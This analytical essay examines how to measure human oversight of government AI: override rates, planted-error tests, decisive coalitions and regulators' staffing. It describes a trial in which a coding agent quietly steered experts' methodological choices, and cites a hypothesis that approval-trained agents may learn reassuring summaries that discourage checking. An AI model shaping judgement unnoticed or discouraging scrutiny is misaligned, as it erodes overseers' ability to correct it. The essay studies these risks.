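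Some of the label removals may have been justified. One of the Energy uses was Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which hardly seems high-impact. But a low count is no more reliable than a high one. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses and that its inspector general called for better classifications in September. A single large department can also move the national figure, since Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory.

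Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. The most troubling change, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, involves a mobile identity tool for travellers. Customs and Border Protection removed the tool's high-impact label without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the tool's risks. ICE moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status and removed its safeguard fields. But the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and supplied details of its safeguards. It also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

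An indicator based on this inventory should therefore keep a copy of every version and record each change of label with the reason for it. The deleted fields are a small loss of public information, whether or not the new definition is better. It is harder to say whether people inside the agencies became less able to correct the tools, because an agency may keep testing a system after its label changes and the inventory would not show it.

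### What other governments disclose

A government can publish the share of its decisions that are automated only if its agencies report what they have automated. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5 percent were in the country's public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and the auditors saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk, similar to the one in the United States.

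The register now has more than 1,300 algorithms, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). Disclosure has improved, but this figure is not comparable with the auditors' 433, because the register covers algorithms in general, while the auditors counted AI systems, including some experiments and some systems that the organisations had since abandoned. A second audit with the same questions would show how much the 5 percent has risen.

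In Australia, an outsider may be able to find out little about which agencies automate decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to do so. Four disclosed that they automate decisions. Two others did not, but other sources suggested that they probably do. The reviewers could not tell whether the remaining 17 do. The true number could therefore be anywhere from four to 23, or 17 to 100 percent. The commissioner believes freedom of information law already requires agencies to publish this information, and the office plans to say so explicitly in its guidelines. If more agencies then come forward, the disclosed number will rise for the same reason that NASA's did.

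Formal transparency about government AI is increasing in rich democracies, but from a low base. The OECD found that 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed use AI in government. Eleven have a law or standard on algorithmic transparency, six have a public register, and eleven audit systems after deployment. The number with a register or a transparency standard rose from 7 of 33 countries in the 2023 survey to 11 of 36 in the 2025 survey. But these figures don't measure how much agencies disclose. Britain has both a standard and a register, and its register holds 131 records. The United States and Germany did not take part in the 2025 survey, and most of its answers describe 2023 and 2024.

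An agency can leave automated decisions undisclosed without breaking any rule. In Sweden, six of the thirteen agencies in the audit did not tell people that a computer had decided their case, and one reason they gave was that no law required it. Swedish law has expressly allowed automated decisions since 2018, but several agencies were already making them without specific permission. An indicator that started with the new law would have missed years of these decisions.

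### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

Even with perfect disclosure, the simple share would be a flawed measure because it gives every decision the same weight. A notice that someone's tax is settled counts as much as a decision to cut off a disabled person's income. Governments tend to automate large numbers of routine decisions first, so the simple share can be close to 100 percent before they automate any hard ones, leaving it almost no room to rise when they do.

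A stakes-weighted share deals with this by giving each type of decision a weight. Let *n* be the number of decisions of one type, *a* the number of those that are fully automated, and *w* the weight for what a wrong decision would cost the person. With the sums taken over all types, the share is

*S* = Σ(*w* × *a*) ÷ Σ(*w* × *n*).

Suppose a government issues 1,000,000 automated tax notices a year, each with a weight of 1. Its officials also make 10,000 benefit refusals by hand, each with a weight of 200. The simple share of automated decisions is 1,000,000 out of 1,010,000, or 99 percent. In the weighted version, the refusals count as 2,000,000, so the automated share is 1,000,000 out of 3,000,000, or 33 percent.

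When the government automates half the refusals, the simple share rises only slightly, to 99.5 percent, but the weighted share doubles to 67 percent.

The weight of 200 is arbitrary, and other choices give very different levels:

| Weight of a refusal | Share before | Share after automating half the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the simple share) | 99% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 67% | 83% |
| 200 | 33% | 67% |
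| 1,000 | 9% | 55% |

The direction of change in the share is therefore more dependable than its level, which means little by itself. If an agency automates refusals and nothing else changes, the share rises under any positive weight. But if it automates one kind of decision and returns another to its staff, the weights can determine whether the share rises or falls. It would be wise to publish the share under several sets of weights, chosen before anyone has seen the data. People will reasonably disagree about the weights, because each one is a judgement about how much a mistake matters.

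The weighted share can also rise when no decision has passed from a person to a computer. If the number of tax notices doubles to 2,000,000 and officials still make all 10,000 refusals, the share rises from 33 to 50 percent. Price statisticians have a similar problem when people change what they buy, and one of their solutions works here. The analyst keeps the number of decisions of each type at its level in the starting year and updates only the percentage of each type that is automated. In this example, the share would then stay at 33 percent.

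If weights prove too contentious, a government could report approvals and refusals separately. A rise in automated refusals from zero would be an early and fairly clear signal that human oversight is eroding. Sweden is well placed to try this because its auditors obtained data on 112 processes, and its parental benefit system already clearly separated automated approvals from human refusals in 2019.

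## Whether the people in the process still decide

Once a person signs a decision, it is no longer counted as fully automated, whether that person studied the file or only clicked a button. The signature establishes who is accountable for the decision, but it is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around the rule. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, the reviewer needs both the authority to change the outcome and enough knowledge to judge the evidence. An agency can prove the authority with a job description, but the knowledge is harder to prove, and reviewers can lose it without any change to the job description.

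Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more work a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In classic flight-simulator studies that the World Economic Forum cites, professional pilots made errors around 55 percent of the time even when they could check information that would have exposed the fault.

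The problem may be worse with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent asks its user for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to the requests. The agent also produces plans, records and messages faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. The paper summarizes the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". It also suggests that if developers train a system on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

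That last step is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence about agents comes from programmers' accounts of their boredom. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge a document it returns, whereas people using an agent have to approve actions in a plan already running. The reply is convincing for agents but less so for a caseworker who reviews one recommendation at a time, because that is closer to judging a document.

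### Override rates

In his RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. The override rate is probably the easiest of these to collect, since a computerised case system can record it automatically, but it is very hard to interpret.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they reject by mistake. The override rate is then

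*O* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The override rate is known, but it depends on three unknowns: how often the system errs, what share of its errors reviewers catch, and how often they reject correct recommendations (*f*). If *f* is zero, an override rate of 2 percent could mean that the system errs 2 percent of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it errs 5 percent of the time and they catch 40 percent of the errors. At an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, both cases would produce 2,000 overrides, but in the second case 3,000 people would receive a wrong decision. A reviewer who rejected every fiftieth recommendation without reading any of them would also have an override rate of 2 percent.

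| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Errors missed per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| 5% | 40% | 0% | 2% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 9,800 |

A trend in override rates is no easier to interpret than a single figure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models three ways reviewers may change as they get used to a tool. They may develop automation bias, tire of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. An override rate that falls from 4 to 2 percent could therefore reflect growing automation bias or well-founded trust, even if the system has not changed.

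Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the override rate with the complexity of the work. This is more informative than the overall trend, because AI systems are seldom more accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. If reviewers override the AI less often as cases get harder, they have probably stopped following the details.

A high override rate is not necessarily good either. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes work by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on judges who departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted the departures, and Black defendants received longer sentences. The judges were using their own judgement, but prejudice may have influenced some of their decisions.

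### Time per case and reversals on appeal

Mitchell and colleagues see a warning sign when reviewers spend less time on each case but approve as many as before, or when they spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. Review time can also fall for good reasons, such as more experienced staff or better-designed screens. Recorded time can overstate attention, since a reviewer may leave a file open during lunch.

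A more reliable version would count approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the file. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes twelve minutes to read, so the caseworkers in the invented benefits agency, who have about three minutes per claim, cannot be reading such files in full. This count can show that review did not happen, but it cannot confirm that slower approvals were reviewed.

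In an appeal, a second person reviews the case afresh, so reversals come closer to measuring results. But they include only the errors that someone contests. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claimants a year, 200 of them appeal, and a tribunal reverses 160 of those refusals. After the court ruling that denies claimants the reasoning behind a recommendation, only 50 appeal and the tribunal reverses 40. Reversals have fallen by three quarters, although the agency makes as many mistakes as before and 80 percent of appeals still succeed. Wrong approvals hardly appear in these figures, because claimants rarely appeal decisions in their favor.

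An agency can avoid this bias by drawing a random sample of finished cases and having experienced staff decide them again without seeing the recommendation or the original outcome. Suppose reviewers overrode 2 percent of recommendations, and the staff find that every override was justified but that 3 percent of all cases still ended in a wrong decision. The system was then wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the reviewers caught two of every five errors. The method is slow and expensive, and it requires staff who can still decide a case unaided.

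### Experiments on officials and experts

Human review is worth measuring because it need not become a formality. The best recent evidence of this comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in which child protection workers decided which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Giving workers real-time support from an algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The workers shifted investigations toward the children at greatest risk without mechanically following the algorithm's predictions. In the researchers' simulations, workers and algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone.

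Judges also resist advice fairly often. *Man and machine* reports a trial in which judges followed the PSA, a pretrial assessment tool, 70 percent of the time. It also reports several other studies in which officials frequently overrode AI recommendations. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. Earlier laboratory studies found that advice had modest effects. In 2019, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found the same year that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's.

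The 70 percent measures agreement, which overstates the tool's influence. If a judge would have reached the recommended decision in 60 percent of cases anyway, the tool changed the outcome in only 10 percent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) therefore defines a judge's responsiveness as the probability of following the recommendation when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. In this example, responsiveness is a quarter, because the judge would otherwise have decided differently in 40 of every 100 cases, and the tool changed the decision in 10 of those.

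Responsiveness may also depend on how many cases come with a recommendation, which makes pilot schemes hard to interpret. Reviewers may judge independently when an agency tries a tool on a tenth of its cases, but defer to it once every case comes with a recommendation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* shows mathematically that the usual trial design, which randomly assigns the tool to individual decisions, can become more misleading the longer the trial runs. This happens if reviewers grow more inclined to agree with a tool that is better than guessing. Giving some reviewers the tool for all their cases and others for none would come closer to full use.

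A trial published in October 2026 found far more deference than the studies of judges did. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advisory service for farms.

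The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible answers. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

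On the four choices, participants went with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the choice of method.

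Participants showed little sign of recognising this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 percent mentioned it. More experience or education did not reliably protect them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

An agency with the same results would report an override rate of 14 percent. That is far below the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence, though it looks healthy next to the 2 percent in the earlier example. Time per case would also be misleading, because people worked faster and better with AI while deciding less for themselves. IT之家 reports that the median analysis took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without, and that serious flaws appeared in 6 percent of the analyses with AI and 55 percent of those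 without.

The trial was small, it used one invented task, and its participants had no legal duty to the farmers. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The 72-point difference between the two versions of the agent is too large for these faults to explain, but it may not carry over to officials. Child protection workers decide the same kind of case every day and may have firmer views than an analyst working with a new dataset. The choices also had no wrong answers, and people may reasonably accept advice when either option will do. The danger is that thousands of offices could use the same model and all favour the same option.

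### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The child protection workers and the data analysts all had AI support, so a count of AI use would not show which group was still deciding. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed metrics do not distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might have lost control of their work, or they might just be getting more done. Krueger suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people using the AI.

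One way to draw the distinction is to classify what happens in each use. Anthropic did this for 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot, looking for cases where the AI might have shaped someone's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that it fundamentally compromised their own judgement. It found the potential for this in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations. These were conversations with a consumer chatbot, so the rate among officials at work could be quite different.

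Interviews and surveys may miss disempowerment because people may not notice it. Krueger counts people's reports that they feel disempowered as evidence, but the data analysts mostly felt that the recommendation was theirs. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had distorted their beliefs or values.

Krueger's more promising proposal is a seeded-error test, in which overseers are sent cases they should flag. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same test for AI agents, using the term "canaries". An agency could build the test from closed cases with known correct outcomes, but it would have to intercept any planted errors that reviewers approve before those errors affect anyone. It should also track how reviewers handle some closed cases with correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get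 a perfect score.

Testing reviewers with planted errors measures the share of errors they catch, which is needed to estimate the system's error rate from the override rate. If reviewers catch 40 percent of planted errors, reject no correct recommendations and have an override rate of 2 percent, the system's error rate is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 percent. This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

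Small tests are too imprecise to show a trend. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 54 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 60 to 50 percent, an agency would need roughly 390 planted errors in each period. The benefits agency could manage this, since its 150 remaining caseworkers would each receive fewer than three. An office with five reviewers would have to pool its results over several years, and the warning might then come too late.

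Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a measure tends to lose its value once people work toward it (Goodhart's law), and that managers may use the results to judge individual staff. Publishing results only for whole offices would reduce the risk of judging individuals. Varying the type of planted error would make the tests harder to recognise, but the agency would then need a fixed core of similar errors to keep figures comparable from year to year.

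One reader of Krueger's note made a different objection, that planted errors probably catch many failures, but mostly those that testers expect and can easily set up. They also miss institutional incentives that make oversight fail even when the reviewer could have succeeded. An organisation may be unwilling to act on a problem because it fears liability, or may respond too slowly to a fault its staff have correctly identified.

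This objection seems right, and it suggests extending the test. An agency could record how often supervisors reverse a reviewer's rejection and how long the agency takes to correct a fault after someone reports it. If reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors but managers ignore their reports, the catch rate gives a false picture of the institution. Targets also matter, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing quotas that punish careful review and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role.

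### Counting who can settle a decision

Even a conscientious reviewer has little influence if others can always outvote them. In their RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux examine which groups have the power to decide, rather than how individuals behave. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

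Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the composition of the minimal ones (how many members are people and how many are AI systems). Human agency can decline if people lose their places in the process (disenfranchisement), AI systems gain places in it (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems shape which options people get to consider (agenda control).

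A hypothetical panel illustrates what the metrics measure. Five people decide licence applications by majority vote, so any three can settle a case. This gives ten possible minimal coalitions of three, all of them entirely human.

If the agency abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three people can settle a case. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and the size of each falls from three members to two. The coalitions are still entirely human, so the composition metric alone would not show the change.

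Suppose instead that the agency gives two of the five seats to AI systems. The panel still has ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is all human. Six contain one AI system and three contain both.

If both AI systems run the same model and always vote the same way, they act as a single voter with two votes. They win if any one of the three people joins them, and the people can outvote them only if all three agree. This leaves four minimal winning coalitions.

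| Panel | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Separate voters in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Three people and two independent AI systems | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems that vote as one | 4 | 1 | 2 or 3 |

The Banzhaf index, an older measure from voting theory, shows how much power the pair has gained. It counts the winning coalitions in which a voter is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without that voter. The AI pair is critical in six coalitions, three with one person and three with two people. Each person is critical in two, one with only the AI pair and one with the other two people. The pair therefore accounts for six of the twelve counts, which gives it half the voting power with 40 percent of the seats, and each person has a sixth.

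Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. The example suggests that the minimum needs careful wording. A rule requiring a person in every decisive coalition would permit this panel, because the two AI systems cannot reach a majority on their own. Yet they have three times the voting power of any human member.

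Agenda control is harder to measure by counting coalitions. If an AI system selects two applicants from thirty and a panel of five people chooses between them by majority vote, the panel still has ten minimal winning coalitions, all made up entirely of people. The analyst would need to extend the model to the selection stage, where the AI system decides alone.

AI advice can have the same effect on a panel that has no AI members. Suppose that each of the five people consults the same AI model and, like the data analysts, follows its preference 86 percent of the time. If they decide without talking to each other, the majority will side with the AI in about 98 percent of cases. Discussion or strong prior opinions might lower that figure. An agency that recorded only who voted would miss the AI's influence and treat the five votes as independent.

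Moon and Boudreaux describe a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition can settle every choice. A jury of twelve people who must be unanimous also meets this condition, because the whole jury is the only decisive coalition. A single minimal coalition is a sign of lost human control when it consists of AI systems or when people cannot change it. The number of coalitions is therefore of little use without information about their members and some evidence of whether people could restore the earlier arrangement, which Moon and Boudreaux also recommend assessing.

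The model's main limitation for government is that AI systems rarely hold a formal vote, so on paper most decisive coalitions will remain human indefinitely. To use the metrics, an analyst would need data on behaviour to decide when a person follows an AI system so consistently that the system in effect casts that person's vote. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

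### The data a real agency would need

An agency would need to log more than a signature for each case. The log should include the AI system's version, its recommendation, any options it ruled out, the time the reviewer spent, the final decision, and whatever a supervisor or tribunal later did with that decision. For a panel, it should also include the voting rule, each vote, and which AI model advised each member, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the votes reflected separate opinions.

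The most valuable item to record is the reviewer's own view before the recommendation appears. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this mainly because it keeps reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it would also let an agency measure responsiveness directly. If reviewers initially disagree with the system in 10 percent of cases and still disagree after seeing its recommendation in 2 percent, they have deferred to it in four out of five of the cases where they first disagreed. Recording a view first takes time, so an agency might require it in only one case in twenty, chosen at random.

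Reviewers should decide some cases without a recommendation from the system. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular unaided work to preserve reviewers' skills, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Reviewers' accuracy on these cases would also show whether they can still do the job. If it drops from 90 to 75 percent over three years, the agency is losing the ability to oversee the system, even if its override rate has not changed.

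These records have to start before the AI system is introduced, because nobody can later reconstruct how the staff decided cases without it. The benefits agency also needs the contractual right to keep them. Its trade-secret clause might stop it from recording which version of the system produced a recommendation, and then the agency could not explain a fall in overrides after an update.

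## Regulators' staff and expertise compared with industry's

Even good records of how officials use AI are of little use if nobody has the skills to examine them. Similarly, a regulator with too few specialists has to take an AI developer's word for how it trained and tested its model. Comparing the regulator's staff with the size of the industry is one way to track this dependence.

### Choosing what to compare

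The best numerator is probably the number of technical staff employed, because they can judge whether a developer's safety test was any good. A budget is easier to look up and covers computing power and contractors as well as salaries, but an agency can have money and still fail to hire. Vacancies and length of service give earlier warning. If an office of 40 specialists replaces half of them every year, its headcount stays the same, but few of its staff have seen an earlier model tested.

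Every measure of industry against which a regulator's staff might be compared has faults. The number of technical staff at developers most closely reflects the gap in expertise, but many of them work on things a regulator never examines. A count of regulated firms gives a start-up the same weight as a large developer. The number of models released tracks the regulator's workload more closely, although a developer can release one model in several versions. Lobbying spending measures pressure on the regulator rather than the gap in expertise, and the figures depend on what lobbyists have to disclose.

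The choice can determine whether the regulator appears to be catching up with industry or falling behind. Suppose a regulator increases its technical staff from 40 to 60 in two years.

| Compared with | At the start | Two years later | Regulator's staff per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' technical staff | 4,000 | 8,000 | Falls from 1 to 0.75 per 100 |
| Regulated firms | 20 | 25 | Rises from 2 to 2.4 per firm |
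| Models released in the year | 20 | 60 | Falls from 2 to 1 per model |

An analyst should therefore choose the denominators in advance and publish the staff numbers alongside the ratios.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has grown steadily. The earliest figures below come from *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Voss, a member of the European Parliament who called the office "massively understaffed". The 2025 count is from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, gave the mid-2026 figures in a parliamentary reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The latest count is from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

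| Date | Whole office | Staff closest to enforcing the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the Act |
| Around September 2025 | More than 125 | No comparable count |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | No new count | 71 in the compliance and advanced-model units |

The whole office grew by about 65 percent in roughly a year and a half. The figures in the right-hand column, which seem to show even faster growth, use different definitions. Voss counted people assigned to the AI Act, while Politis counted everyone in two units. The safety unit also has more than one figure. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put what appears to be the same unit at 36 people in July. Placing that figure after Virkkunen's would suggest a decline that may never have happened.

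Planned posts are a less reliable guide to the office's staffing than filled ones. In 2025 the office intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, but in mid-2026 it still reported "more than 140". The size and date of the next expansion are also uncertain. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions to become available during 2027, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives a figure of 53. These plans may overlap, so adding the figures together could count the same posts twice.

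#### More staff and more work

The office's duties grew over the same period. Rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the office gained the power to enforce them a year later, and the Digital Omnibus made it responsible for some AI systems as well as models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warned that these additions would worsen its staff shortage.

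If staff grows by a fraction *g* and the workload by a fraction *h*, staff per unit of work changes by

(1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*) − 1.

The office's staff has grown by 65 percent, so if its workload has doubled, it has about 18 percent fewer people per unit of work. Workload has no agreed unit, so the true figure is unknown. But in December 2024 the office was still helping to draft a code of practice for rules that did not yet apply, so its work has probably grown by more than 65 percent since then.

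Staff can also be compared with an estimate of need. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By September 2026, eight think tanks had made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If all 71 people in the two units count toward the target, the office has 44 percent of the recommended staff, and 40 more people would bring it to 69 percent. If only the safety unit counts, the office has about a quarter.

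Both estimates depend on a target set by people who want a larger office. Voss had asked for more than 200 people in the same two units by the end of 2025. An estimate from public auditors, based on how long each task takes, would be more credible. Still, an outside investigation by the New York Times, based on more than 20 interviews, reached a similar view. It found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

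National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk AI systems, are harder to assess because some countries were late to name them. Governments had until August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contacts for eight of the 27 countries. The list may have been out of date, but tracking staff numbers in all 27 could hardly have begun by then.

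### The United States and Britain

Brookings counted 318 US federal job listings that specified AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' April 2026 report, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. The monthly average fell from about 27 to about 11, but the later count excludes part-time roles, which may exaggerate the drop.

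The workforce cuts of early 2025 also fell on recent hires, because agencies can dismiss people more easily during a probationary period, which can last up to three years. At least a quarter of AI job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so much of the new expertise was in the group easiest to remove. Nobody knows how much of that expertise left. Some listings may not have led to hires, and many of these jobs involve building or buying AI for the government rather than regulating companies.

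Federal agencies rely heavily on contractors to develop their AI. Contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the developer. An agency that loses its own specialists may have nobody left who can question the contractor.

#### Three budgets for one American center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the federal government. There are at least three published figures for its 2026 budget. Members of Congress, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put it at $10 million out of $55 million for NIST's AI work. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11.0 million as the base for the following year's request. IFP, an American think tank, counts $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from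 a government technology fund. A chart that switched from the $10 million definition to the $15 million one could show 50 percent growth even if funding had not changed.

The administration asked Congress to raise the figure to $28.0 million for 2027, even though its request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14 percent. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had lost some of its staff.

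IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In IFP's model, a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing power.

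#### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to regulate them, is much larger. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported "roughly 100 employees" in May, but that figure probably covers only technical staff, of whom the institute lists more than 100.

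The New York Times also reports £360 million of government money for the institute. This must cover several years, because ABC News reports that the American center's $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million a year. Comparing the £360 million with one year of American funding would greatly overstate the gap.

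### Pay, vacancies and departures

Pay alone does not explain why some of these bodies hire more easily than others. AI Office job advertisements that Transformer examined in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Staff below senior level at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), close to the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.

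The AI Office also requires EU citizenship and takes months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. Several of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work there, so a regulator can recruit despite a pay gap, but it then depends on people willing to give up a great deal of money.

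Unfilled senior posts are a useful warning because one missing person can delay many decisions, and an annual headcount does not show which posts are empty or how often they change hands. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant the following autumn. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser by the end of July 2026. At the American center, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

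Staff also move both ways between regulators and industry. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American center's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. At least two AI Office employees moved to the British institute that year, so the EU lost their skills but they stayed in public service. A useful series would therefore record where people came from, how long they stayed and where they went. It should count hires from industry as a gain in expertise, and also as a possible conflict of interest where they may return to a former employer.

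### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to depend, legally, on experts employed by Boeing, a company it regulated. Congress had long allowed the FAA to let qualified company employees check designs on its behalf. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, manufacturers could select and manage these employees themselves. The practice made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

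When Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (32 percent) to the company. By November 2016, before the aircraft carried passengers, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent), according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. A little over 40 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change or did not understand it. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

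The staff ratio can explain only part of what went wrong. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA, and a larger regulator can be deceived too. Airline safety had also improved for decades while the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. But the FAA had few employees who could have caught what Boeing left out. Congress encouraged further delegation in a law signed weeks before the first crash, then tightened the rules in December 2020, after the second.

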